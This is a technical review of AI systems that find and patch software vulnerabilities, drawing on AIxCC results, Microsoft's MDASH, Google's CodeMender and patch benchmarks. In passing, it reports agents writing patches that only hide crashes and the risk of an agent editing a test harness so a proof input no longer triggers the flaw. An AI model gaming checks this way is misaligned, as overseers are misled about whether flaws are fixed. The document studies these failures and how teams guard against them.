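The gap between the languages comes partly from how the contest was set up. Of the 40 flaws in C, 21 were in Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd. The organisers planted mostly flaws that a fuzzer could find in those three because they wanted the challenges to test patching and the handling of duplicates. The Java challenges included many flaws that make a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. Java programs also tended to need more structured inputs, and OSS-Fuzz had poorer seeds for them. Fuzzing would probably find a smaller share of flaws in a typical C project than 30 out of 40, but the contest results can't show how much smaller.

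The fuzzer ran only on harnesses known to lead to a flaw, while a contestant might have dozens to choose from. But the fuzzer had much less machine time. The whole test took 8,906 CPU-hours, while Team Atlanta planned for about 18,000 core-hours on a single challenge (about 1,500 cores over the 12 hours of a full scan). With that much time, plain fuzzing might have found a few of the 22 as well.

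More machine time is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Fuzzing Brain's system added only model-written PoVs to plain parallel fuzzing, and it found several flaws that the test fuzzer missed. Also, most of the 22 were in delta scans, and an ordinary fuzzer doesn't use the change as a hint.

### The flaws that made the difference

Several of the 22 flaws could be triggered only by input in a complicated format. One in curl, a tool for transferring data, required messages in which every field begins with its type and length. Others required a valid spreadsheet or a PDF containing a particular kind of form. Random changes usually make such input invalid, so the program rejects it long before reaching the faulty code. A model can learn the format from the code that reads it, then write a script that builds valid input.

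Other flaws were in code that runs only after the program has checked or converted its input. The program might decompress the data, decode characters from a web address, or accept only text that matches a pattern. If a fuzzer changes one byte of compressed data, the result often fails to decompress, and the fuzzer gets no feedback on whether the change was otherwise useful. A model can instead choose the uncompressed data first and then compress it.

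The contestants also found flaws in curl where the source code did not directly show how an input would reach the faulty part, because the program chose which function to call while it was running. Zhang and colleagues take the PoVs for these flaws as evidence that the systems could reason about such calls.

Contestants also missed some flaws that the plain fuzzer found, mostly for practical reasons. Some projects came with their own fuzzing tools, which did not fit the contestants' setups. Wireshark produced 47 harnesses of 455 MB each, enough to exhaust a machine's disk or memory. A flaw in the video decoder dav1d involved a calculation whose result was too large for its type. The most common sanitizer does not check for this, so a search using it could run the right input and still report nothing. Only Trail of Bits handled this flaw successfully.

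Both the fuzzer and the contestants missed the same seven flaws. The two in C were in curl and required inputs produced by exact calculations, such as encrypting text and then changing its encoding. The models kept making up the results. A script could have done these calculations correctly, and many of the systems already ran scripts written by models, so better use of existing tools might have been enough. The systems used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

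In Java, the hardest case was a single harness for pdfbox, a library that reads PDF files. It had six planted flaws, four that made the program hang and two that used up its memory. Hangs leave little evidence to tell one from another, so a system could easily mistake a new flaw for one it had already found. The easiest hang also made the other flaws harder to reach, because the program stopped there and further fuzzing mostly triggered the same hang. A system could have patched that flaw in its own copy of the code and kept searching, but no team tried this during the contest.

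## How a suspected flaw is confirmed

Search agents produce far more suspected flaws than maintainers have time to read about, so most systems check them automatically before anyone sends a report. The most convincing check is to run the program on an input and watch it fail. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Pogorelec that a report with a working exploit leaves engineers little to do because they can verify it right away.

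### Reproducing the crash

A program outside the model's control reproduces a crash by running the PoV on a fresh test build. Naptime's controller did this, so a model could not succeed just by claiming a crash.

AddressSanitizer, the most common sanitizer for C code, puts a guard area around each block of memory the program reserves, marks blocks the program has released, and checks every read and write. In the picture viewer, the 65th character of a caption would land in the guard area after the 64-character space. The sanitizer would then report the type of error, the line of code and the stack trace, which is the chain of function calls that led there.

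The system can compare the sanitizer's message with what the agent suspected. If the agent predicted an overflow in the caption code and the sanitizer reports one there, the explanation is probably right. If they don't match, the flaw can still be real, as with Big Sleep's first SQLite crash, but the agent has to correct its explanation or the report will point the maintainer to the wrong code.

One run is sometimes too few to confirm a flaw. A flaw in systemd, which manages background services on Linux, crashed only on the second execution of the same input. The AIxCC organisers ran each proof of vulnerability (PoV) 100 times by default, so they would have seen the crash. Zhang and colleagues found that systems that ran the input only once had discarded valid PoVs. Those systems could have avoided this loss, since repeating a run usually takes little compute compared with the model calls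 that produced the input.

A reproduction can also fail because of the test setup. When Microsoft tried its MDASH system on the CyberGym benchmark, some otherwise sound inputs failed because the agent had written them in one fuzzer's format and the task required another's. The wrong sanitizer can hide a real flaw, as happened with dav1d. A failed reproduction is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one.

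### Removing duplicates

A fuzzer that has found a way to trigger a flaw tends to keep triggering it. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

The AIxCC teams removed duplicates by comparing inputs, stack traces and sanitizer messages. Comparing inputs catches only identical files, so the other two comparisons catch most of the duplicates. Theori and Fuzzing Brain also used language models to group PoVs that looked different but seemed to have the same cause.

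It is hard to decide how similar two crashes must be to count as the same flaw. Suppose the picture viewer has one faulty function for copying captions, and both the main window and the thumbnail code call it. The two stack traces differ, but there is only one flaw. A system that compares only the function where each crash happened would correctly treat these crashes as one flaw, but it would also merge two separate flaws in the same function.

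In shadowsocks, a program for routing internet traffic through another server, the organisers counted five distinct overflows in one large function that reads JSON, a common text format for data. They differed only in their line numbers, and systems that grouped crashes by function or by general similarity merged them into one.

In the contest, a duplicate PoV lost points only for lateness, while a team that wrongly merged two flaws could lose all the points one of them was worth. It therefore made sense to split crashes when in doubt. Outside the contest the tradeoff is different, because a maintainer has to read every duplicate.

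MDASH can group findings by patch, counting two findings as one if the same change would fix both. This suits maintainers better because the count matches the number of fixes they need to make. The five shadowsocks flaws would probably count as one, since they repeat the same mistake and some contest systems fixed them all together.

A finding can also become a duplicate while it waits for someone to read it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks Anthropic's public list of findings, which had two marked as duplicates in early September 2026 and about 1,650 in early November. VulnCheck, a security company that has criticized the project, argues that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports sit in a queue. That is plausible, but Anthropic updates the list in infrequent batches, so part of the increase may reflect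 when it recorded the duplicates rather than when they arose.

### Why logic errors are harder to confirm

Sanitizers work well for memory errors because no program, whatever its purpose, should write outside the memory it has reserved. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's security researchers concentrated on memory corruption because crashes and sanitizer messages leave little doubt that a flaw is real.

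A logic error breaks a rule specific to one program. The wolfSSL flaw mentioned earlier, for example, made the library accept forged signatures. The library also accepts signatures in normal use, so the run looks normal unless the checker already knows that this signature is forged.

To confirm a suspected flaw, an agent has to work out what the program should do, then write a test in which it does something else. Running the test is easy, but the agent may be wrong about what the program should do. For example, if a picture viewer opens any file that a caption links to, that could be a serious flaw or a documented feature. A test that opens a file this way would pass in both cases.

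A program can check for some logic errors if somebody writes the rule in advance. In Java, for example, a sanitizer can monitor the functions that open files or run commands and stop the program when an attacker's data reaches one. Team Atlanta and Shellphish both extended the standard sanitizers for the contest.

Other kinds of flaw remain difficult, including two that need not cause a crash. Taesoo Kim, a member of Team Atlanta who now leads a security research lab at Microsoft, identifies both as difficult in Microsoft's *From research to reality*. In the first, a program departs from a formal specification, and the model has to reason about exact wording and untidy code at the same time. The second is a side channel, in which a program leaks secrets through something like its response time.

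### What the contest systems did with false alerts

The AIxCC final included 13 static-analysis alerts, five of them false, which tested whether systems could reject false alerts as well as confirm real ones. A single proof of vulnerability (PoV) is enough to confirm an alert, but rejecting one requires arguing that no possible input can trigger the flaw, for example because an earlier function always refuses captions longer than 64 characters.

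Of the three teams that relied mainly on PoVs, Fuzzing Brain answered seven alerts and got all of them right. Trail of Bits answered one, also correctly, but its system had stopped working partway through the final. Team Atlanta answered eight and got two wrong by matching real PoVs to false alerts. A real crash near the code named in an alert could easily cause this mistake.

42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish instead asked language models to judge the alerts, which let them answer "incorrect". They got 10 and 9 of the 13 right, only slightly better than the 8 that a system would have got by answering "correct" every time. Thirteen alerts are too few to rank the methods with any confidence. The teams also had little reason to work hard on this task, because a right answer earned at most one point, compared with up to six for a patch.

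Still, the results show that requiring a PoV keeps errors low but leaves a person to sort out the false alerts. Letting a model reject alerts saves that work but risks discarding real flaws.

### How MDASH filters its findings

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, which introduced the MDASH system in May 2026, describes how agents first argue about a finding and then try to prove it where possible. Several of MDASH's builders came from Team Atlanta.

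MDASH begins by indexing the code and studying past commits to work out where an attacker might get in. It then scans the code with more than 100 specialised agents, which the team designed by studying past flaws and their patches. Each agent looks for a narrow type of mistake. Taesoo Kim explains that a model with one long list of things to look for gets distracted and can miss a bug it would otherwise find. A general-purpose model runs alongside the specialists and catches more than half of the bugs, though mostly the shallow ones.

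At this stage each model's job is to find as many flaws as possible, so the later stages have many findings to remove. The next stage is the debate. The team based it on their experience of reporting bugs to developers, who often reply that the behaviour is intended and documented, even when the program crashes. One agent plays that developer and looks for reasons to dismiss the finding. Another plays an attacker and argues that the finding has security consequences worth fixing.

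If the agents cannot agree, MDASH assigns the finding lower confidence, and later stages check it more thoroughly. A finding becomes more credible if the sceptical agent fails to refute it. Microsoft assigns different models to different roles. Cheaper models handle much of the debating, and a second leading model serves as an independent check. Using different models helps because two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

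Agents can argue about whether a suspected flaw is real before anything crashes. One of the Windows flaws, for example, was in IKEEXT, a service that helps set up encrypted network connections. The program copied a record that contained the address of a block of memory, but it did not copy the block itself. Both records then pointed to the same block, and the program released it twice, which can let an attacker take control. The relevant code was spread over six files, so the mistake was not visible in any single file. The best evidence was that the developers had handled this kind of copy correctly elsewhere in the same codebase, which made it hard to argue that the faulty version was intended.

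After the debate, MDASH merges duplicate findings. A proving agent then tries to confirm each remaining suspected flaw by writing an input that reaches the suspicious code and makes it fail. For a flaw in a PDF viewer, the input would be a PDF that crashes the viewer. Debating first makes sense because writing such an input can take a lot of work.

According to Microsoft, a finding without a proof is in practice just another entry in a triage backlog. Building some inputs requires knowledge that general models lack. Microsoft's engineers therefore wrote a plugin for CLFS, a Windows component that manages log files, so that the agents could build log files valid enough to reach the suspect code.

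Only some types of bug can go through the proving stage. For many logic errors, the debate between models may be the last automated check, and its outcome is weaker evidence than a crash.

### Microsoft's results

All the published figures for MDASH come from Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. They describe the system as a whole, so they cannot show how much the debate contributes.

In the first test, Microsoft used StorageDrive, a sample device driver from its job interviews for security researchers. MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in the driver and reported no false positives. Microsoft had never published the code, so it is unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

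This is a good result, but it comes from one run on one small target. Even if each report had a 10% chance of being false, all 21 would be true about 11% of the time (0.9²¹). Flaws that Microsoft planted for job candidates may also be easier to find than those that remain in Windows for years.

The second piece of evidence is a list of 16 flaws in Windows networking and login components, which Microsoft published with its May 2026 security updates. Microsoft rated four of them critical and presents all 16 as part of the May release, although it also says it patched two of the critical ones in April. These flaws are stronger evidence than planted ones because they were in code that Microsoft ships and its engineers had to fix them. However, the list includes only confirmed flaws, so it doesn't show the false-alarm rate.

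Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would have found flaws that the company later confirmed:

| Component | Past flaws over five years | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| CLFS driver | 28 | 96% |
| TCP/IP driver | 7 | 100% |

Microsoft cautions that these results do not predict how many future flaws the system will find. The team built the specialised agents by studying past flaws, so the scores would be too high if any of these 35 cases were among those it studied. The scores also do not measure false alarms, since a system that flagged every line would find every past flaw.

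The GitHub pilot gives a better idea of how much filtering real projects need. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, about 95% of the findings never became separate reports. Some of those may have been duplicates or minor bugs, so 95% is not a false-positive rate, but without the filtering, maintainers would have had to read them all.

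### The early test of OSS Scanner

Anthropic's early test of 97 high- and critical-severity findings covered 48 projects. The penetration testers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Met Anthropic's standard for coordinated disclosure | 85 |
| Real, but a duplicate of a known issue or another finding | 11 |
| Invalid | 1 |

Duplicates were a much bigger problem than false alarms. Even so, Anthropic warns that the scanner can overstate a flaw's severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong. Reproducing a crash does not correct either mistake. The same overflow might be critical in a program that reads files from strangers but harmless in one that reads only its owner's settings.

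The experience of curl, which joined OSS Scanner in autumn 2026, suggests that less severe findings are more open to dispute. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) describes receiving an automated email on 5 November with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one medium and 44 low, and listed another 23 findings as ordinary bugs. The claimed vulnerabilities came with inputs or scripts to reproduce them, and many had suggested patches.

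Four days later, VulnCheck found that 34 of the reports were public. Curl's maintainers had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, rejected 19 and not yet decided on nine. VulnCheck treats the rejections as a reason to doubt the 94.2% accuracy that Anthropic claimed for its findings at the time.

The comparison is not quite fair, because curl can decide that a reported bug is not a vulnerability and still accept that the bug is real. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the project's label for rejected reports covers bugs with no security risk and bugs with too little risk for its "low" rating. Curl then handles them like any other bug. The 19 rejections could therefore include many correct descriptions of faulty code. But OSS Scanner had called all 19 vulnerabilities, and curl's maintainers had to establish that they were not.

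## How a patch is written and tested

A patching agent can test a patch by running the PoV again. If the input still crashes the program, the patch has failed. Zhang and colleagues found that all seven AIxCC finalists built their patching around the same loop. An agent works out what caused the crash, writes a change and tests it. If a test fails, the agent gets the error output and tries again. Once a patch passes, the system compares it with its earlier patches to avoid duplicates and then submits it.

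*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes one such loop in more detail. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the code, so the agent cannot damage the original. The agent receives the sanitizer's report and the source of the 20 functions that an earlier stage ranked highest. It can look up other code, and it edits files by replacing text. After each edit, a separate program makes three checks:

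1. It compiles the patched program with AddressSanitizer.
2. It runs the PoV again.
3. It runs the project's existing tests.

The run ends with the first patch that passes all three, or after 150 turns without one.

The agent's first attempt to fix the caption flaw in the picture viewer might not compile because of a misspelled variable. The second might allow 65 characters instead of 64, and the sanitizer would stop the program again. The third might reject captions of exactly 64 characters, which are legal. The PoV would no longer cause a crash, and only a test with a full-length caption would expose the mistake. If the project had no such test, the agent would submit the bad patch. Researchers call a patch that passes the automatic checks "plausible", whether or not it is correct.

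Every attempt needs a new build, which is why Wireshark took so much of Team Atlanta's time. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team's patching system sped up builds by reusing earlier work. For C, a tool that saves compiled pieces of a program worked on 107 of 110 OSS-Fuzz projects and cut build time by 55% on average. For Java, sharing downloaded libraries between agents cut build time by 66% in the projects where this was possible.

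### Finding the cause

The sanitizer reports where the program failed, but the mistake can be somewhere else. *PatchBench* (2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler turns a script into instructions, which its virtual machine runs. The compiler packed some arguments incorrectly, which later made the virtual machine read outside its memory.

An agent added a check at the point of the crash. This stopped the PoV but protected only one of the virtual machine's several routines that read arguments. The compiler also still packed arguments wrongly in scripts that didn't crash. The project's developers fixed the compiler instead.

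To trace a crash to its cause, an agent needs to move around the code much as a programmer would. Martian, one of Team Atlanta's agents, can look up where a name is defined, search every file for a piece of text, and read part of a file. In a delta scan, the agent may have to look outside the recent change, because that change may only have switched on a feature that exposes an old mistake. The patch then belongs in the older code.

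Four of the finalists used a separate component to find the cause of a bug, so that the model could concentrate on the cause before writing a patch. Shellphish also had a version that used no language model. It combined stack traces, static-analysis reports and other evidence in a weighted vote on the likely cause.

Hangs are harder to trace because a hung Java program usually leaves no stack trace. Team Atlanta's system ran the program again and recorded its chain of function calls 30 times. If the program is stuck in a loop, the same functions should keep appearing.

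### CodeMender

*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's patching agent as it was in October 2025. The agent ran on Gemini Deep Think models, which use extra computation to reason before they answer. Like Naptime's agent, it had a debugger and a code browser. It also had tools for static analysis, fuzzing and observing the program as it runs.

Two other tools are particularly suited to patching. Differential testing runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. An SMT solver determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. For example, it could check whether any path through the patched picture viewer still lets a caption longer than 64 characters reach the copying code. Popa and Flynn list these tools but do not say how often CodeMender uses each one or how much it helps.

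CodeMender also has a critique tool, a language model that compares the original code with the changed code and looks for unintended differences in behaviour. In one of Google's examples, the tool found that a function the agent had modified no longer did the same job, and the agent corrected it. This comparison can catch mistakes that the project's tests don't cover. But a security fix has to change how the program handles some inputs, so the model must judge which differences the fix needs, and it can get that wrong.

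Two other patches required more than a check at the crash site. In the first, the crash report showed a write past the end of reserved memory, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested XML elements. The final patch changed only a few lines. In the second, the flaw concerned how long an object stayed in memory, and CodeMender had to modify the project's own generator for some of its C code.

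In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects of up to 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it. Google did not publish how many patches the reviewers or maintainers rejected, so it is unclear how reliably the agent writes acceptable patches.

Popa and Flynn promised technical papers in the following months, but Google does not seem to have published any. Most of the later detail comes from product documentation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* reports that in July 2026 Google turned CodeMender into a cloud service, which can also prove that flaws exist by building and running exploits in the customer's test environment. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* lists support for C, C++, Go, Java, Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Rust and Ruby.

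According to Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs*, the service follows the usual loop of writing a candidate patch, applying it to a copy of the code, building and testing that copy, and then rerunning the exploit. The customer supplies the command that builds and tests the code, so a customer whose command only compiles the program would get a much weaker check.

The service's default model in September 2026 was Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line. The 72 fixes are not evidence of how well this model writes patches, though it may well be better at it than the Deep Think models of 2025.

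### Removing a class of flaw from libwebp

In all of this work, CodeMender reacts to a known flaw. It can also work proactively, rewriting code to make a whole class of flaws harder to exploit. Google's example is libwebp, a widely used image compression library. In 2023 attackers used a buffer overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without any action by the user.

CodeMender added annotations for the compiler option -fbounds-safety to parts of the library. An annotation specifies how much memory a pointer may reach, and the compiler adds checks that enforce the limit. In the picture viewer, an annotation would set the size of the caption space at 64 characters, and the program would stop before writing the 65th. A sanitizer adds similar checks to a test build, but the -fbounds-safety checks stay in the version that users run.

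Adding annotations doesn't require a PoV. If an annotation conflicts with the code, the compiler reports an error, which the agent uses to make its next change. The project's tests then show whether the new annotations have broken anything. The agent can therefore finish annotating a file even though nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

Popa and Flynn write that the annotations would have made the 2023 flaw unexploitable "forever", along with most other buffer overflows in the annotated parts of the project. The mechanism supports much of this strong claim, because the check works even if no one has found the flaw. But the underlying mistake remains, and an attacker could still use it to make the program stop. The protection also depends on building the library with the option switched on, and it does not cover other memory errors, such as using memory that the program has already released.

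### From an OSS-Fuzz crash to a patch

In the pipeline Google introduced in July 2026, OSS-Fuzz sends CodeMender the details of a crash and the relevant source code. Kilian and Ingram write that the agent explores several possible explanations in parallel before settling on a cause and writing a patch. The system then tests the patch in an isolated environment, where it must compile, stop the crash and pass the project's functional tests. During the beta phase, Google engineers also review the patches.

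The pipeline covers only memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects, a much narrower range than the cloud service covers. Google doesn't explain the limit, but these are the flaws that sanitizers confirm most reliably. Projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz don't need to change any settings to receive the patches.

Google starts from fuzzer findings because fuzzing costs little and produces few false alarms. Fuzzing also helps the patch loop because every crash comes with an input that the system can rerun. If CodeMender started from a model's unconfirmed bug report, it might write a patch for a flaw that doesn't exist.

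However, the pipeline cannot patch vulnerabilities that fuzzing doesn't find. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, on Chrome's V8. Over six months, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. This comparison tends to underestimate the overlap, and separate experiments put it at roughly 60%. Even at 60%, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two tools. That share could be quite different in an ordinary OSS-Fuzz project, because V8 is an unusual target with its own specialised fuzzer.

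*Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz* tested the same basic idea on past OSS-Fuzz flaws. It adapted AutoCodeRover, an agent that normally fixes bugs from written descriptions. The adapted agent instead ran the crashing input and used the code that executed to find the relevant functions. The agent produced plausible patches for 61% to 72% of the flaws.

### One agent or several

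The AIxCC finalists differed mostly in how they varied their attempts. A model that fails to fix a flaw may fail in the same way if it tries again with the same information.

42-b3yond-6ug used one agent design with 16 combinations of settings. The combinations differed in temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and in what the prompt contained, such as a stack trace or earlier failed patches. Fuzzing Brain also used a single-agent design but wrote 23 strategies for it, which differed in how much code and what background knowledge they gave the model. Lacrosse started with cheap models and moved to more expensive ones if those failed.

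Other teams divided the work. Trail of Bits had separate agents for finding the cause, retrieving code, writing the patch and learning from failures. Theori's patching agent could ask a second agent about the source code, so it didn't have to do all the reading itself. Shellphish paired a full agent with a much simpler patcher that gathered the context with program analysis and then asked a model just once for a patch.

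Team Atlanta used the most agents, with eight. It designed six of them, including one built for a model the team had trained itself, and the other two were the open-source coding agents Aider and SWE-agent.

The contest scores are a poor guide to which approach works best, because several systems lost points to crashes and software bugs unrelated to how they wrote patches.

### Patches without a PoV and checks after the patch

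Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse also wrote some patches without a PoV and submitted them late. This approach could help with flaws like the four in pdfbox that went unpatched because no system had found an input that triggered them. But the loop's remaining checks are weak evidence that such a patch works, because the unpatched program already compiles and may well pass all its tests. Fuzzing Brain asked a language model to judge whether each such patch fixed a real flaw or only appeared to.

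Shellphish applied a similar judgement to all its patches, and Team Atlanta used a model to check whether a patch fixed the root cause. Team Atlanta also rejected any patch that changed a harness or a file other than source code. Otherwise, an agent could appear to fix a flaw by editing the harness so that the PoV no longer reached it.

Rerunning one PoV tests only one route to the flaw. Team Atlanta and Fuzzing Brain used a single PoV while an agent was drafting a patch, which kept each attempt quick, and tried more PoVs before submission. Fuzzing Brain and Shellphish also briefly fuzzed the patched program, for five minutes in Shellphish's case. In the picture viewer, fuzzing could reveal that long captions still cause an overflow in the thumbnail code, if the harness reaches that code. It would not catch a patch that discards every caption, because the patched program never crashes.

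### Choosing the smallest set of patches

A system that writes a separate patch for each PoV will submit duplicates. Suppose PoV A crashes a picture viewer through its main window and PoV B crashes it through the thumbnails. One patch adds a check to the main window and stops only A. Another adds the check to the copying function that the main window and thumbnails share, and stops both A and B. The system needs to submit only the second patch.

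Four teams' systems looked for the smallest set of patches that stopped every known PoV. 42-b3yond-6ug recalculated the set hourly, which let it consider more PoVs together, while Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Shellphish recalculated whenever a new PoV arrived. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug considered only the PoVs that no earlier patch had stopped. Trail of Bits and Shellphish reconsidered every PoV, which can produce a better set but may lead to a second patch for a flaw already fixed.

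### Continuous repair with PatchIsland

In most research on automatic patching, an agent gets one known flaw at a time. But a fuzzer that runs continuously produces a stream of crashes, many of them duplicates, and the patching system has to keep working for days. Kim and colleagues designed PatchIsland for this situation, and it did Team Atlanta's patching in the AIxCC final.

A coordinator first tests each crash against the patches the system has already written. If one of them stops the crash, the coordinator treats the crash as a duplicate. Otherwise it passes the crash to four workers, each of which tries its agents one after another. When a worker returns a patch, the coordinator tests it on the crashes still waiting and drops any that the patch stops. It also checks whether the new patch can replace an older one.

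In the contest, this process removed 65 of 122 PoVs as duplicates. It can't group crashes until it has a patch, so 17 PoVs for two unpatched flaws stayed in the system. A bad patch could cause a worse problem by hiding other flaws. If an agent patched the picture viewer by discarding all captions, every other flaw in the caption code would also stop causing crashes, and the coordinator would wrongly dismiss those flaws as duplicates.

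Even with a good patch, it can be hard to decide what counts as one flaw. In shadowsocks, the function that reads JSON required too few remaining characters before reading "true", "false" or "null". PatchIsland had a PoV only for "true", but its patch corrected all three errors, which the organisers had counted as separate flaws. A maintainer would probably welcome that patch. But Kim and colleagues warn that merging patches can produce a "superman patch", a complicated change that deals with several problems at once.

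The coordinator accepts the first patch that passes its checks. This avoids waiting for a worker that has failed, and early patches scored more in the contest. But some agents quickly produced patches that removed a function or made it return early, and these would often have been accepted if the agents had simply competed on speed. Each worker therefore starts with the agents that most often wrote correct patches during development. The workers also use models from different companies, so that one company's usage limits don't stop them all.

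Kim and colleagues later tested five of the agents on 92 flaws from the contest's published challenges. They gave each agent five attempts at every flaw and counted a success if any attempt produced a plausible patch.

| Agent | How it works | Flaws patched, out of 92 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | Gathers code and revises its patch in one long exchange, with at most 10 evaluations | 84 |
| Prism | Divides analysis, patching and evaluation between teams of agents | 84 |
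| Vincent | Works out what rules the code should follow before changing it | 83 |
| Martian | Uses one agent to find the fault and another to edit the function | 76 |
| ClaudeLike | Calls an analysis agent whenever it needs more information | 72 |
| Any of the five | | 87 |

PatchIsland as a whole also patched 84 flaws. Using all five designs would have patched only three more flaws than MultiRetrieval or Prism could alone with five attempts, so variety doesn't seem to matter much for the number of plausible patches. MultiRetrieval has no separate stage for finding the cause, yet it did as well as any other agent. Such a stage may still be useful, because a patch that hides the crash without fixing its cause can also pass these checks.

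The stronger argument for several agents is reliability. During the contest, Martian failed when a tool it relied on did not start, and MultiRetrieval hit its model provider's usage limits, but other agents completed the patches. The coordinator had no backup, so when a broken file link in systemd stopped it from starting work on that project, three flaws went unpatched.

Of the same 92 flaws, Trail of Bits' Buttercup patched 57 and Theori's RoboDuck only 16. Kim and colleagues had to separate the patching components from the rest of the rival systems to compare them, and doing so may have broken something. RoboDuck's result looks especially doubtful because it produced 19 accepted patches for 28 flaws in the contest. PatchIsland produced 31 accepted patches for 43 flaws there, the most of any team. It cost more to run than either rival in the later tests because its designers assumed that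 model credits would be plentiful.

One of the 31 patches fixed a previously unknown flaw in pdfbox. A PDF's pages are arranged in a tree, and a malformed file could make pdfbox loop through the same part of the tree forever. PatchIsland's patch recorded the places already visited. While the organisers were still evaluating the results, pdfbox's maintainers merged a fix identical to PatchIsland's except for one blank line. Kim and colleagues do not know whether the merged fix came from their system.

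## How often the patches are wrong

Passing every automatic check shows only that the patched program behaves acceptably on the inputs tested. A picture viewer's tests might open a few hundred pictures, but the viewer has to handle any file a user gives it. The tests also probably cover the flawed code poorly, because thorough tests might have exposed the flaw years earlier.

Rerunning the PoV tests even less, because a patch can stop that input and still fail on others that trigger the same flaw. To build the *PatchBench* benchmark, a University of Maryland team fuzzed each program for ten minutes, starting from the one known PoV. This produced a median of 33 more triggering inputs per flaw.

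The patching loop contributes to wrong patches because it stops once a patch passes the agent's checks, even if the patch is wrong. To measure the real error rate, researchers need a check that the agent did not have.

### Two simple agents and two reviewers

Zhang and colleagues used human reviewers as that check. Their post-contest test compared MultiRetrieval with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and tried three times to patch each of the 63 planted flaws. They started from a known PoV, so they did not have to find the flaws themselves. Two people then independently reviewed the patches that compiled, stopped the PoV and passed the project's tests.

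| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Of those, patch was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) |

These figures appear to count a flaw as fixed if any of an agent's three runs produced a correct patch, so the error rate for a single patch is probably higher.

Checking the patches cost far more than writing them. The manual review took two person-weeks, while the model fees for both agents came to about $341.

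### Five kinds of error

Some patches stop a symptom without fixing its cause. Several of the Java flaws made a program loop forever, and a common patch stopped the loop after a fixed number of repetitions. The program no longer hangs, but a large, legitimate file might now hit the limit. PatchIsland's pdfbox patch was better because it removed the cause of the endless loop.

Other patches fix the bug in only one place. In two of the C projects, a faulty memory function left its caller with a pointer to freed memory. Agents cleared the pointer in the calling code but not inside the function, so any other code that called the function could still fail in the same way.

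A patch can also remove the flaw but change something users rely on. The image library libavif uses neighbouring pixels when it converts between colour formats. One patch mishandled those pixels, so the colours at the edges came out wrong, but the project's tests still passed.

Some patches add a new bug. One patch to shadowsocks inserted an extra early exit from a section of code, which made part of the program's encoding logic unreachable.

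The last kind of error comes from not knowing the program's subject matter. A network packet includes a field for its length, but the sender may have filled it in wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, so Wireshark has to distinguish that length from one it has verified. Patches for one Wireshark flaw confused the two. Both are ordinary numbers in the code, so an agent has to know how the project handles packets to tell which one to trust.

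### The finalists' own patches

The full AIxCC systems mostly did better than these two agents, and they correctly patched 16 flaws that neither agent could. Zhang and colleagues give the share of submitted patches that were correct for five teams:

| Team | Patch accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shellphish | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 79.2% |
| Theori | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23.3% |

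Zhang and colleagues found that the invalid patches behind the two low figures came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the systems wrote patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. The low figures therefore do not mean that these systems got most flaws wrong. If a system submits the same mistake 20 times, its accuracy falls sharply even though it has failed on only one flaw. Theori had 19 accepted patches, which at 31.7% accuracy implies about 60 submissions.

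Zhang and colleagues attribute Shellphish's 100% to its strict patch filtering and to which challenges it happened to patch. They do not conclude that it had solved the problem of semantically incorrect patches. Shellphish also earned less than a third of Team Atlanta's patch points.

The more accurate systems shared some practices. They tested patches against several PoVs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review the result. It is hard to know how much each practice helped, because there were so few teams and they differed in so many other ways.

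### Why earlier benchmarks looked so good

Fix rates on patch benchmarks have risen quickly. Google's early work on patching fuzzer crashes with language models had a 15% fix rate, according to Meta (2025), which introduced the AutoPatchBench benchmark. In 2026 the Maryland team ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with the GPT-5.6 Sol model, on the existing benchmark SEC-bench, and it passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks.

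This score is hard to trust because SEC-bench tests each patch only on the original PoV and uses old public flaws whose fixes may be in the models' training data. The team measured how closely the agents' patches resembled the developers' own, ignoring differences in comments and wording. On average, it classed 25% as memorised because they were so similar.

That label may be too strong for some of them, because there may be only one sensible way to write a missing length check. Models given only the faulty code and some context matched the developers' fixes less often, in 11% of cases. The team suspects that the agents' extra context helps them recall the old fix, but it could also help them work out the right fix themselves.

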